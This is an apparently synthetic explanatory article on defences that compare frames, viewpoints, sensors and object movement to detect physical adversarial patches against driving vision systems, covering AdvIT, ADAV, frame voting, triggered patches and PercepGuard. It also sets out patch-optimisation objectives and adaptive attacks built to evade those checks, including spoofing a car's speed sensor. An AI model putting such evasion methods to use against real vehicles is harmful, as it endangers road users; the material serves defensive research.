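# Consistency checks across time, viewpoints and sensors against physical adversarial patches

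## Physical patches and what a consistency check compares

A physical adversarial patch is a pattern printed, displayed on a screen or projected into a scene to make a vision model err. A vision model is a neural network that takes a camera image and returns labels such as "stop sign" or "person". The pattern reaches the model through the camera, without the attacker touching the model's software or image files. Cars, drones and robots that rely on such models usually observe an object many times as they pass it, often with several cameras and sometimes with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. A consistency check compares descriptions of the same scene from different times, viewpoints or sensors, and raises an alarm when two of them disagree by more than a threshold.

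In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed an early patch, a set of black and white stickers for a stop sign. They stuck the stickers on a real sign and photographed it from fifteen positions between 5 and 40 feet away. Their classifier, trained on seventeen common American road signs, labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph. They then filmed the sign from a car that approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and took every tenth frame. The classifier gave the same false label in 84.8% of those frames. The experimenters cropped the sign out of each image by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign first. With rough random crops, the share of "Speed Limit 45" labels fell to about 70%.

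An adversarial patch can be displayed on a screen instead of printed on a sticker. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, attached flat screens to the back and left side of a parked car and moved a camera around it from four metres away. They attacked YOLOv2, an object detector, which outputs a labelled box for each object in an image. Over a quarter circle, the best patches stopped the detector from returning the label "car" in 80% of frames. In some of those frames it returned "bus" or "truck" instead, which would hardly change how another vehicle drives, so the team also optimised patches against all three labels. Those patches succeeded in 72% of frames, and the detector mostly returned "cake", "boat", "person" or "traffic light". The images on the screens changed with the camera's position, though the experimenters switched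 them by hand. Man, Muller and colleagues, in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, later drove around with a 40-inch monitor on the back of a vehicle. The patch does not have to touch its target. Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a screen on one moving vehicle to make another misread traffic signs.

These attacks have one of three goals. A hiding attack makes an object vanish, a creating attack makes a non-existent object appear, and a misclassification attack changes an object's label. Hoory and colleagues compared losses that show how hiding differs from misclassification inside a detector. YOLOv2 gives every candidate box an "objectness" score, which estimates whether the box contains an object, and discards boxes that score below a cut-off. Lowering that score hides a car, while lowering only the score for "car" leaves the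 box in place with the wrong label. The difference matters to a defender because a mislabelled object still has a position and movement to test, while a hidden object is missing from that camera's detections and can only be exposed by another source of evidence.

### From the camera to the brakes

A driving system turns images into steering and braking in several stages. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences in automated driving, divides the system's work into perception, localisation (finding the vehicle's own position), prediction and planning. Perception begins when the detector receives a video frame and returns boxes, each with a label $c$, two centre coordinates, a height and a width. A tracker then links these boxes across frames, typically by predicting where each known box should be next and matching the new boxes to those predictions.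 The resulting sequence of boxes for one object is a track. The prediction stage estimates where the object will go, the planner chooses a trajectory, and a controller carries it out.

A patch acts at the start of this chain, and its effect has to persist through the later stages. A tracker may carry an object through a few missed frames, and a missed car far ahead may not matter yet. Shen and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the published work tested attacks or defences on a whole driving system. They tested stop-sign attacks on a whole system across 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and the results often contradicted those for the detector alone.

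The stages also give a defender outputs to compare. Man and colleagues point out that existing systems predict an object's label and its track separately, so one camera already provides two outputs about the same object. A planner trained end to end, from sensor input to trajectory, may offer fewer intermediate outputs to compare, and it is not immune to patches either. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four such planners in simulation. On one driving log, a patch optimised for collisions succeeded against all four, while a random texture left collision rates unchanged. Over a much larger set of logs, one planner's performance dropped by only 3.3% at most.

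### How an attacker computes a patch

The attacker looks for a pattern that works from many positions at once. Eykholt and colleagues wrote the problem as

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\Big[J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS}(\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, a set of colour changes. The mask $M$ is one where the attacker may put a sticker and zero elsewhere. Each $x_i$ is an image of the object drawn from $X^V$, a distribution of views at different distances, angles and light levels. The function $T_i$ moves the pattern with the object, so if the sign is tilted in $x_i$, the pattern is too. The model is $f_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants. The loss $J$ is small when the model outputs that label, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over views.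 The middle term measures the size of the pattern using a $p$-norm, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping it faint.

The last term, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, the attacker multiplies together that colour's distances to all the printable colours, then adds up these products. A colour that exactly matches a printable one adds nothing to the score, because one of its distances is zero. Hoory and colleagues dropped this penalty because they used screens. They kept the penalty on abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, because a camera at some distance would not capture such changes clearly.

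Averaging the loss over simulated views is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). At each step the computer samples a new set of transformations, applies them to the current pattern, measures the average loss and adjusts the pattern to lower it. The transformations can include rotation, rescaling, lighting, camera noise and the rendering of a 3D object. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and correctly labelled it a turtle in 2. The attack was less successful with a baseball meant to pass for an espresso, which got the intended label in 59 of 100 photographs. A wider range of transformations generally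 requires a larger change to the object.

EOT optimizes for average success across views, so an attack can still fail at particular ones. In the drive-by test of the stickered stop sign, roughly one sampled frame in seven did not return "Speed Limit 45". Eykholt and colleagues expected a vehicle to take a majority vote over frames, which would discard those readings. A consistency check would treat them as evidence of an attack, but an attack may not produce any. The same team's full-size printed poster of a stop sign, with fainter changes spread over its surface, gave the false label in every sampled frame. In 2017, researchers disputed how far such results extend to a car's whole approach.

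### Two accounts, a distance and a threshold

Let $A$ and $B$ be two accounts of the same scene, and let $d(A,B)$ measure how far apart they are. The check raises an alarm when

$$d(A,B) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. Honest accounts differ a little, because boxes jitter and sensors sit in different places and fire at different moments, so $\tau$ has to leave some room. When the accounts are labels, $d$ can be as simple as 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Shen and colleagues describe the technique as cross-checking the attacked information either against another source, ideally an independent one, or against properties that the information itself ought to have. Six of the nine defences in their survey worked this way. The main choices of $A$ and $B$ are these:

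| What the check compares | Account A | Account B | A disagreement might be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | the current video frame | earlier frames | a sign that changes its label halfway through the approach |
| Views | one camera | a second camera, or the same one after moving | an object that only one viewpoint reveals |
| Sensors | camera | lidar | a solid shape in the road where the camera reports nothing |
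| Label and movement | the detector's label | the object's track | a "person" keeping pace with motorway traffic |

An alarm does not identify which account is wrong. The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret, because $d(A,B)$ is small both when the two accounts are right and when they are wrong in the same way. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes supposedly redundant sources fail together, and a patch in view of two cameras running the same model is an obvious possible cause. A system with several sensors does not necessarily check them against each other, since sensor fusion can combine their readings into one estimate without testing whether they agree.

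### A true signal and a false reading

A consistency check can compare raw signals (pixels, laser returns) or interpretations of them (labels, boxes, tracks). The choice matters a great deal for patches, because a printed patch is a real surface and a check of the raw signals alone has little to detect. The patch moves with the sign it is stuck to, grows at the right rate as the car approaches, reflects light as ink does and returns a laser pulse from the correct distance. Two cameras record the same pattern from two angles. Man and colleagues make this criticism of a defence that examines optical flow, the apparent motion of pixels from one frame to the next. They point out that a patch can keep its flow consistent across frames and still fool the detector.

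Other attacks do falsify the signal. In lidar spoofing, an attacker fires a laser at the sensor so that it records points where no surface exists. These points may violate the rules by which solid objects block one another. Screens are an intermediate case. A fixed picture on a monitor behaves much like a print, but a picture that switches as the camera moves produces a change visible in the pixels, although harmless displays in shop windows and on advertising boards do this too.

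A printed patch corrupts the model's reading of an object. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases its defence on the fact that a misread object keeps its physical properties, such as the space it takes up. A car that the detector calls a person is still as wide as a car and still moves like one. A check can try to catch this contradiction between the false label and the object's physical properties, but the contradiction is larger for some pairs of labels than for others. A stop sign misread as a speed-limit sign is still a flat, motionless plate on a pole, so its movement doesn't contradict the false label.

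### The attacker who knows about the check

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence and optimised to evade it too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds a point about timing: the attacker goes last, after the defender has fully specified the defence, and only the threat model (the agreed limits on what the attacker can do) restricts the attack. In the notation used here, the attacker takes the patch objective and adds one more term,

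$$\mu \cdot \max\big(0,\; d(A,B)-\tau\big)$$

with $A$ and $B$ computed from the patched scene and $\mu$ setting the weight. The term falls to zero exactly when the check stays silent. The optimiser then searches for a pattern that fools the model and the check together.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed how much a detector's success rate can drop when attackers account for it. They examined ten methods for detecting manipulated images and defeated all of them. One method used a second neural network to tell manipulated pictures of handwritten digits from natural ones, and it caught 98% of the attacks that ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then merged the classifier and detector into a single function and attacked that. Every attack succeeded, with only about 10% more distortion of the image. The detector had learned to recognize features of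 attacks that ignored it, and attacks designed to evade it could avoid those features.

Testing a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it shows little. Such a test can show that existing patches happen to leave a trace, but not that a working patch must leave one. Of the eight defence papers in the survey by Shen and colleagues, only three reported any adaptive test, and even a reported test may be too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, and no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen.

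Some researchers think this standard is too strict. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) argues that an attacker can learn about a classifier by querying it but may be unable to query the detector that protects it, and may not know which of many possible detectors is in use. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a secret check whose alarms outsiders cannot see. It seems weaker for a car, which anyone can buy and drive past a test patch, and which may reveal the detector's result by braking or handing control to the driver. Carlini and Wagner also attacked detectors whose parameters they could not access. They trained a substitute in the same way and attacked it.

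*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing defences, but that some defences hold up better than others. One defence that looked for abrupt pixel changes failed once the attacker made the patch smooth, because a patch works well without them. Defences that relied on traits common to patches in general did better, since suppressing those traits also weakened the attack. A consistency check should likewise be hard to satisfy without weakening the attack.

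### Counting the errors

The true positive rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of benign cases that do. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that fool the system and, if there is a defence, also escape detection. For misclassification, Man and colleagues compute it by multiplying the share of objects whose label changes by one minus the true positive rate.

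Suppose a team tests patches on 200 cars, and the detector misreads 160 of them. The check raises an alarm on 144 of the 160, a true positive rate of 90%. The other 16 attacks work and go unnoticed, so the attack success rate is 16 in 200, or 8%. The team also runs the check on 1,000 ordinary cars and gets 50 alarms, a false positive rate of 5%. Patches are rare on real roads, and if one object in 10,000 carried a working patch, the check would produce about 555 false alarms for every genuine one. Raising $\tau$ would cut the false alarms but let more attacks through, so the false positive rate and the attack success rate each mean little without the other.

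An attack's measured success also depends on what is counted. Hoory and colleagues report the share of video frames without the label "car", while Man and colleagues count whole objects tracked across many frames. An attack that succeeds in 80% of frames might defeat a tracker on every drive or on none, depending on where the other 20% fall.

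## Comparing each video frame with earlier ones: AdvIT and ADAV

The simplest way to check a camera's output for consistency is to compare it with the same camera's output from a moment ago. This requires no extra sensor and no knowledge of how cars or people behave, only a stored output and a rule for how much the next one may differ. But ordinary video also changes as cars turn, lorries pull out and trees block signs, so the check has to either correct for this motion, as AdvIT (2019) does, or leave room for it in the threshold, as ADAV (2024) does.

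### AdvIT: moving an old frame into the present

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for detecting manipulated frames in a video. A neural network first estimates the optical flow from an earlier frame to the current one. AdvIT adds a little random noise to this flow, then shifts the earlier frame's pixels along it to produce a pseudo-frame that approximates the current frame. It runs the vision model on both the pseudo-frame and the real current frame, and flags the current frame if the two outputs differ too much.

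The method suits attacks that edit a video file by adding faint noise computed separately for each frame. This noise depends on the exact pixels of its frame. Shifting an earlier frame to make the pseudo-frame disrupts any noise in it, so the model's output on the pseudo-frame tends to differ from its false output on the current frame.

For object detection, Xiao and colleagues measured agreement using boxes alone. They matched each box in the pseudo-frame to the box in the current frame that overlapped it most, then divided the area of the overlap by the total area the two boxes covered. The consistency score is the average of these ratios. Hiding an object lowers the score. Relabelling an object without changing its box does not lower it, because the score ignores labels. Adding a false box to the current frame does not lower it either, because the average includes only boxes in the pseudo-frame.

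Xiao and colleagues report detection rates above 95% across object detection, human pose estimation, action recognition and semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel). Even when the earlier frames contained independently computed noise, the AUC for object detection was at least 97%. The AUC is the probability that a random attacked frame looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Larger changes were harder to catch, and patches have no set limit on how much they can change each pixel. When the attacker could alter pixels by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels instead of 2, the AUC fell from 98.3% to 83.5% with one earlier frame, and from 99.9% to 95.2% with five.

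The team also attacked its own check. Let $g$ be the vision model, $R$ the flow estimator, $X_t$ the current frame, $E_t$ the attacker's change to it and $Y_t$ the false output. The attacker minimises

$$\ell\big(g(X_t+E_t),Y_t\big)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell\Big(g\big(\mathrm{warp}(R(X_{t-i},\,X_t+E_t)+\alpha_z,\;X_{t-i})\big),Y_t\Big)$$

The first term is small when the model errs on the current frame. The double sum averages over $N=30$ random draws of the flow noise $\alpha_z$, as in EOT, and is small when the model makes the same error on all $k$ pseudo-frames. Xiao and colleagues found that the detection rate stayed almost the same against this attack. But $E_t$ changes only the current frame, so this attacker can influence a pseudo-frame only by corrupting the flow estimate, whereas a patch stuck on a van changes every frame, including the earlier ones.

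Man and colleagues, who later built PercepGuard to check labels against movement, objected to AdvIT on the grounds that a patch can keep its optical flow consistent. When AdvIT warps an earlier frame, the patch moves with the sign beneath it, so the model can make the same mistake on the warped frame as on the current one.

*Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, by Xie, Wang and colleagues, supports the objection with measurements, though for digital noise rather than patches. The noise varies smoothly across the picture and through time. AdvIT, using three earlier frames, detected only 10% to 22% of it, with false positive rates of 2% to 5%. The AUC was between 54% and 65%, compared with at least 97% for three attacks that computed noise frame by frame. The smoothness was enough to evade most detection, even though Xie and colleagues had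 not optimised the noise against AdvIT. An attacker could also target the flow estimator, since *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019) extended patch attacks to the networks that compute flow.

A patch that moves smoothly is also easy to track, which can help a defender who has found it by other means. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, search one frame in ten for a small region that dominates the network's first layer. To save computation, the system uses optical flow to predict where that region will be in the frames between, and masks it there without searching again. The flow plays no part in deciding whether there is an attack. On videos of people wearing real adversarial T-shirts, the detection rate rose from under 5% to over 93%.

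### ADAV: comparing outputs half a second apart

A simpler check skips the flow and compares the model's outputs directly. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) combined a comparison of adjacent frames with a second phase that reduces the perturbation. Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, built a two-stage defence for patches on the road. ADAV targets hiding attacks, in particular patches that make a detector lose most or all of the objects in view. For each frame it works as follows:

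1. ADAV runs the detector, YOLOv5s, whose raw output describes 25,200 candidate boxes.
2. It takes from a queue the output stored half a second earlier and computes the mean squared error between the two: the average of the squared differences.
3. If the error does not exceed a threshold $k$, ADAV accepts the frame and adds its output to the queue.
4. If the error exceeds $k$, ADAV computes the gradient of the error with respect to every pixel, a map of which pixels contribute most to the change. It adds up the gradients in overlapping windows of 20 by 20 pixels. Any window whose sum exceeds $\tilde{x}+\lambda Q$ counts as part of a patch, where $\tilde{x}$ is the median sum in that image, $Q$ the interquartile range and $\lambda$ a tuned constant.
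5. It paints those windows a neutral colour, runs the detector again and stores the new output in the queue.

The cut-off in step 4 varies with the image so that a sudden lighting change, which affects the whole picture, should not make any one window stand out.

Mu tested ADAV on 100 dashcam videos, each in a clean and an attacked version, totaling 240,000 frames. The patches were digital overlays, so the test didn't involve printing, lighting or perspective. Each patch appeared between one and ten seconds after the start of the video, moved smoothly between random points and varied from 0.2 to 2 times its original size. For patches above 0.8 times the original size, ADAV flagged 95% of attacked frames (recall), and 83% of its alarms were correct (precision). For smaller patches, recall dropped to 52% and precision to 71%. Mu considers smaller patches less important because they are weaker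 attacks.

But a "large" patch here is very large. The original covered 9.8% of the input image and spanned nearly a third of its width. If the overlays kept those proportions, a camera with a 60-degree field of view would have to be about two metres from a 60-centimetre poster for it to appear at 0.8 times the original patch's size. For a two-metre panel on the back of a lorry, the distance would be about seven metres. For most of a car's approach to a patched road sign, the patch would appear at the smaller sizes, where ADAV caught about half of the attacked frames.

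The standard score for detectors is mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or adds false boxes. Mu compared ADAV with several older defences. The best of these under attack was local gradient smoothing (LGS), a filter that smooths abrupt pixel changes in each image.

| | mAP, attacked | mAP, clean | Frames per second, attacked | Frames per second, clean |
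|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.22 | 0.46 | 63 | 63 |
| LGS | 0.30 | 0.38 | 35 | 35 |
| ADAV | 0.36 | 0.44 | 20 | 56 |

The patches lowered the undefended detector's score by 0.24, and ADAV recovered 0.14 of that. On clean video, ADAV lowered the score by only 0.02. Under attack, it processed 20 frames a second, while the dashcams recorded 30.

In Mu's measurements, the error between two clean frames half a second apart averaged 25.5, with a standard deviation of 6.2. When one of the frames had a patch, the error averaged 46.9, with a standard deviation of 4.7. If both follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 37 is $(37-25.5)/6.2\approx1.85$ standard deviations above the clean average, so about 3% of clean frames would exceed it, or roughly one a second at 30 frames a second. The same threshold is $(46.9-37)/4.7\approx2.1$ standard deviations below the attacked average, so the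 check would miss about 2% of attacked frames.

The measured results are worse. Mu's precision, recall and accuracy together imply that ADAV flagged about 19% of clean frames, nearly six a second, and still missed 5% of frames with large patches. No threshold on the two normal curves gives both error rates, so the real distributions evidently overlap more than the curves do. ADAV can tolerate many false alarms because its second stage may find nothing to mask and leave the frame unchanged, but this false alarm rate would be too high for a car that braked at every alarm.

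### When the reference is already wrong

ADAV assumes that its stored output from half a second ago is clean, including the output from the first half-second of video, which it uses to fill its queue. Because ADAV detects a patch's arrival, it may miss one that is already there when the video begins. Mu suggests that LGS could clean the first half-second, but in the tests LGS recovered only a third of the mAP lost to the patches. No test patch appeared in the first second. If a car starts up behind a patched van, the same objects are missing from the current and stored outputs, so the error stays small and ADAV accepts the frame. ADAV may raise an alarm only when the van drives away and the hidden objects reappear. The gradient map could then highlight the pixels of those real objects, and ADAV would mask them.

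ADAV can also miss a patch that appears too gradually. A patch's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so for a car travelling towards it at 10 metres a second, a patch 60 metres ahead grows by about 9% in the next half-second, while one 10 metres ahead doubles in width. If a distant patch hides objects one at a time as it grows, the change at each step may stay below the threshold, and ADAV stores each slightly poorer output as the reference for a later frame. Using a reference from three seconds earlier would make the growth easier to detect, but traffic also changes more in three seconds, so the threshold would have to be higher.

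A single missed frame can lead ADAV to miss later ones. At 30 frames a second, it compares frame 100 with frame 85, and frame 115 with frame 100. If it wrongly accepts frame 100, then frame 115 probably lacks the same objects, so the error is small and ADAV accepts that frame too. The mistake can repeat every fifteenth frame until the patch leaves the view. If a patch stays in view for five seconds, the frames form fifteen interleaved sequences of ten comparisons each. If ADAV misses 2% of attacked frames, as in the worked example, and misses are independent, about one sequence in six will contain a miss. A tracker could probably bridge the resulting two or three bad frames in every fifteen, but neighbouring frames look alike, so misses are likely to come in clusters. With a small patch and a 52% chance of detection at each comparison, most of the sequences would contain a miss within a second.

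Mu ran no adaptive attack. Mu argues that a patch that changes while in view still has to pass the temporal check, which is a fair point about sudden changes. An attacker who knew about ADAV could include its error in the patch's training objective and also settle for a smaller effect. Mu trained the patch to suppress every detection, but hiding one pedestrian might leave most of the 25,200 candidate boxes almost unchanged. Because ADAV averages the error over the whole output, hiding that pedestrian could produce a smaller error than an ordinary bend in the road.

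### Voting over frames

A majority vote uses earlier frames without assuming that any of them is clean. Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, start with a single-image detector called VisionGuard, which is unrelated to another vehicle defence of the same name. It changes the image's brightness, runs the sign classifier on both versions and raises an alarm if the output probabilities differ by more than a threshold, since a false label should be less likely than a true one to survive the change. The video version repeats the test on recent frames and declares the sign attacked if at least half raise an alarm.

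Let $p$ be the probability that the single-image detector is right. Kaur and colleagues prove that the vote does better than a single image if $p>0.5$, the detector's outputs on different frames are independent, and the number of frames $L$ satisfies

$$L > \frac{2\,[\ln 2-\ln(1-p)]}{(2p-1)^2}$$

For $p=0.9$ this means 10 frames. For $p=0.6$ it means 81, or 2.7 seconds of video. (A caption in the paper gives half these values, which does not match the formula.)

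Frames that show the same sticker in the same light are unlikely to be independent, so if the detector is wrong about one frame, it is probably wrong about the next. Kaur and colleagues filmed real signs, with and without stickers, in videos averaging 12 seconds. Voting over all earlier frames raised VisionGuard's accuracy from 85.4% to 98.6% on clean speed-limit signs and from 97.3% to 99.8% on attacked stop signs. They then replaced VisionGuard with a detector designed for digital noise. On attacked speed-limit signs, it classified 34% of single frames correctly, and voting reduced its accuracy to 11.2%. Voting favors the answer a detector gives most often, even when that answer is wrong, so an attacker who can pass the brightness test in most frames benefits from the vote.

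### Patches that stay dormant until triggered

Some patches have little effect until the attacker activates them. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a printed patch that works only when a sound signal disturbs the camera's image stabilisation and blurs the picture in a particular way. The researchers drove a small test vehicle towards the patches at about 5 km/h and scored each attack on its best 150 consecutive frames, about five seconds of video. Patches optimised for the detector in use hid a stop sign in 100% of those frames and created a false one in 86.4% on average. In separate tests, two methods that look for unusually influential image regions located ordinary patches well but never fully masked an untriggered TPatch.

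In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead used visible triggers, either coloured light on the patch or an object beside it, such as a traffic cone. Different colours could make the same patch hide a stop sign or change its label.

A sudden trigger suits ADAV, because the stored output is clean and the objects vanish from one frame to the next. A sudden trigger is worse for a majority vote, because every frame before it counts as clean. If the attack stays dormant for five seconds, a vote over the whole video needs another five seconds of alarms to change its result, while a vote over the last 30 frames needs about half a second. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing each frame's image quality with the previous frame's and giving less weight to results from degraded images. But if the blur is steady, only the first blurred frame differs much from the one before it.

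The attacker can also place the trigger before the car arrives. If a cone is already standing beside the sign, the patch doesn't switch on while the sign is in the camera's view, and it behaves like an ordinary patch whose effect grows as the car gets closer. In physical tests by Jiang and colleagues, the cone-triggered patch hid the stop sign from YOLOv5 in 50.5% of frames at 8 to 10 metres and 95.1% at 2 to 4 metres.

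## Checking an object's label against its movement: PercepGuard

A patch that fools the detector in every frame can pass a check that compares frames, but the object's movement may still contradict its label. PercepGuard, which Man and colleagues presented in 2023, tests for this contradiction. It uses only the output of the detector and tracker, so it applies whether the false label comes from a sticker, a screen, a projector or a light shone into the lens.

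### A second label from the boxes

For each object, the tracker supplies a sequence of boxes $b_1, b_2, \dots$, where $b_i=(x_i,y_i,h_i,w_i)$ holds the centre coordinates, height and width in frame $i$. PercepGuard passes them to a recurrent neural network, which takes a sequence one element at a time and updates a stored summary at each step:

$$g_i = R_\theta(b_i,\,g_{i-1}),\qquad c'_i=\arg\max_k\; C(g_i)_k$$

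The vector $g_i$ is the summary after frame $i$. $R_\theta$ is the update, with the same learned parameters $\theta$ at every frame, and $C$ is a final layer that turns the summary into a probability for each class $k$. The network's only input is four numbers per frame, with no pixels. The most probable class, $c'_i$, is the label predicted from the movement. Once the track is long enough, PercepGuard raises an alarm in any frame where $c'_i$ differs from the detector's label $c$.

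Those four numbers carry a lot of information. Man and colleagues first looked at BDD100K, a collection of dashcam videos from American roads. Cars cluster in the middle of the picture, while pedestrians appear at the sides, more often on the right because Americans drive on the right. The team then plotted where objects that started near the centre were five frames later. Cars tended to stay there, while pedestrians tended to move right, because someone on the pavement far ahead appears near the centre and moves towards the edge as the car with the dashcam approaches. A pedestrian's box is also usually taller and thinner than a car's.

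Man and colleagues trained the network on about 5,000 objects from five classes: bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. On benign test videos it gave the correct class 95% of the time, so its false positive rate was 5%. Its accuracy stopped improving at four or five frames, which the team equates to 0.17 seconds by assuming a camera that records 30 frames a second. But the videos ran at five frames a second, so five frames covered nearly a second of driving. At 30 frames a second, an object moves only about a sixth as far between frames, so five frames may not show enough movement to classify it.

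The classes have to be coarse, because a car, a bus and a truck move in much the same way. Man and colleagues argue that coarse classes are enough for safety, since the dangerous confusions are between vehicles and people. For a second dataset, recorded in the driving simulator Carla, they used only three classes: vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs. With those classes, a stop sign misclassified as a speed-limit sign is still a traffic sign, so the check can't detect the error.

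Movement can settle cases that a single frame leaves open. An object labelled "person" in the centre of the picture could be someone crossing the road in front of a waiting car, or a mislabelled van driving ahead at 40 mph. Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with SCEME, an earlier defence that tests whether each object fits its surroundings within one frame. PercepGuard detected 98% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, a better trade-off than SCEME achieved. The team also combined the two ideas by feeding SCEME's descriptions of an object over five frames into a larger recurrent network, which detected 98% of attacks at a false positive rate of 3%. Another defence, NIC, checks for abnormal activity inside the image classifier. It failed when the attacker displayed a photograph of a person, because the photograph contains no adversarial noise.

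### Changing the boxes along with the label

An attacker who knows about PercepGuard needs a pattern that makes the detector output "person" and also makes it draw boxes that move like a person's. Let $X=(x_1,\dots,x_N)$ be the video, $\Delta=(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N)$ the attacker's changes to it and $\bar c$ the label the attacker wants. Man and colleagues wrote the problem as

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\lVert\Delta\rVert+\mu_{MC}\,L_{MC}+\mu_{ST}\,L_{ST}$$

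$$L_{MC}=\max_i\Big[\max_{c\neq\bar c}P(x_i+\delta_i,c)-P(x_i+\delta_i,\bar c)\Big],\qquad L_{ST}=\max_{c\neq\bar c}p_c(B'')-p_{\bar c}(B'')$$

$P$ is the detector's confidence in a label. The misclassification term $L_{MC}$ uses the attacker's worst frame, so it drops below zero only when the detector is more confident in "person" than in any other label in every frame. $B''$ is the sequence of boxes the detector returns for the altered video, and $p_c$ is the probability the recurrent network gives class $c$. The stealth term $L_{ST}$ drops below zero when the network also outputs "person". The team set $\mu_{ST}$ to 0 for an attacker unaware of the defence. For the adaptive attacker, they set both weights to 100, which makes success far more important than a faint pattern.

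In one of the paper's examples, a car follows another at 30 mph. The unaware attack changes the label to "person" but leaves the box as wide as a car, so PercepGuard raises an alarm. The adaptive attack also narrows the box to an upright strip in the same place. PercepGuard accepts this because a pedestrian in front of a slow or stationary car produces similar boxes. The box's shape is easier to falsify than its position because the patch is on the car and cannot move the box far from it.

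Man and colleagues tested attacks that turn cars into people on BDD100K, with square digital patches in an image of 416 by 416 pixels:

| Patch side (pixels) | Unaware: mislabelled | Unaware: detected | Adaptive: mislabelled | Adaptive: detected | Adaptive: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83.47% | 99.63% | 73.25% | 98.74% | 0.92% |
| 40 | 89.41% | 100% | 80.49% | 90.33% | 7.78% |
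| 60 | 92.94% | 100% | 87.60% | 85.67% | 12.55% |

With the largest patch, about one in eight adaptive attacks both changed the label and escaped detection. Having to evade the check reduced the share of objects the attacker could mislabel by about ten percentage points with the smallest patch, but only five with the largest. A good consistency check should be hard to satisfy, and this one gets easier as the patch grows. Man and colleagues reply that a 60-pixel patch is impractical because it would cover the whole rear of most cars in the dataset.

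They also altered the boxes directly, without a patch, to measure how large a change is needed to fool the recurrent network. In over 87% of 181 sequences, the altered boxes had an overlap ratio of 50% or less with the originals, by the same measure that AdvIT uses. Cutting a box to 40% of its width, for example, gives a ratio of 40%. So a slight change is usually not enough, and the attacker has to make the detector badly wrong about the shape of the car.

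It's unclear whether these tests overstate or understate the defence's robustness. The optimiser used fixed weights and at most 1,000 steps, and a more patient attacker could tune both for each video. But the objective also lets the pattern change from frame to frame, which is possible on a screen but not in print, and a digital overlay isn't degraded by printing, glare or distance.

PercepGuard did much worse when the attacker could alter the scenery. Man and colleagues simulated a projector that could change anything in view except the sky, an area covering over half of the picture. The share of mislabelled cars, 88.08%, was about the same as with the largest patch, but detection fell to 42.35%. A pattern on the road and walls around a car moves the car's box a lot but barely changes its label. The paper reports an attack success rate of 62.7% for this test, but its own formula gives $0.8808\times(1-0.4235)$,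 or about 51%.

### Adding the car's own speed

An object's bounding box shows its movement relative to the camera. When a car with a camera follows a van at 30 mph, the van's box hardly moves. The box of a pedestrian standing in front of the same car while it is parked hardly moves either. The car's speed distinguishes the two cases, because a pedestrian whose box hardly moved while the car drove at 30 mph would have to be running at 30 mph.

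Man and colleagues therefore extended the network's input from four numbers per frame to ten, adding three for the car's own velocity and three for the object's velocity relative to it. The car's speed sensor supplies the first three and lidar or radar the others. They trained and tested this version on the Carla recordings, with random noise on the velocities to imitate sensor error. In benign traffic the extra numbers made almost no difference, and accuracy stayed at about 92%. They mattered under attack. The team gave the adaptive attacker a 60-pixel patch and then let it falsify the other sensors as well:

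| Sensors the attacker controls | Mislabelled | Detected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 88.76% | 99.35% | 0.6% |
| Camera and lidar | 89.90% | 97.88% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 90.47% | 85.26% | 13.33% |
| Camera, speed sensor and lidar | 90.85% | 72.74% | 24.76% |

Controlling the lidar helps the attacker little, because the network can also estimate relative speed from the boxes, such as when a van's box grows as the gap closes. The network can't estimate the car's own speed this way, so if an attacker makes the speed sensor report that the car is moving very slowly, an upright box in the middle of the lane becomes plausible again. Man and colleagues point out that a speed sensor is hard to attack, because the attacker's equipment has to be within a few centimetres of the vehicle.

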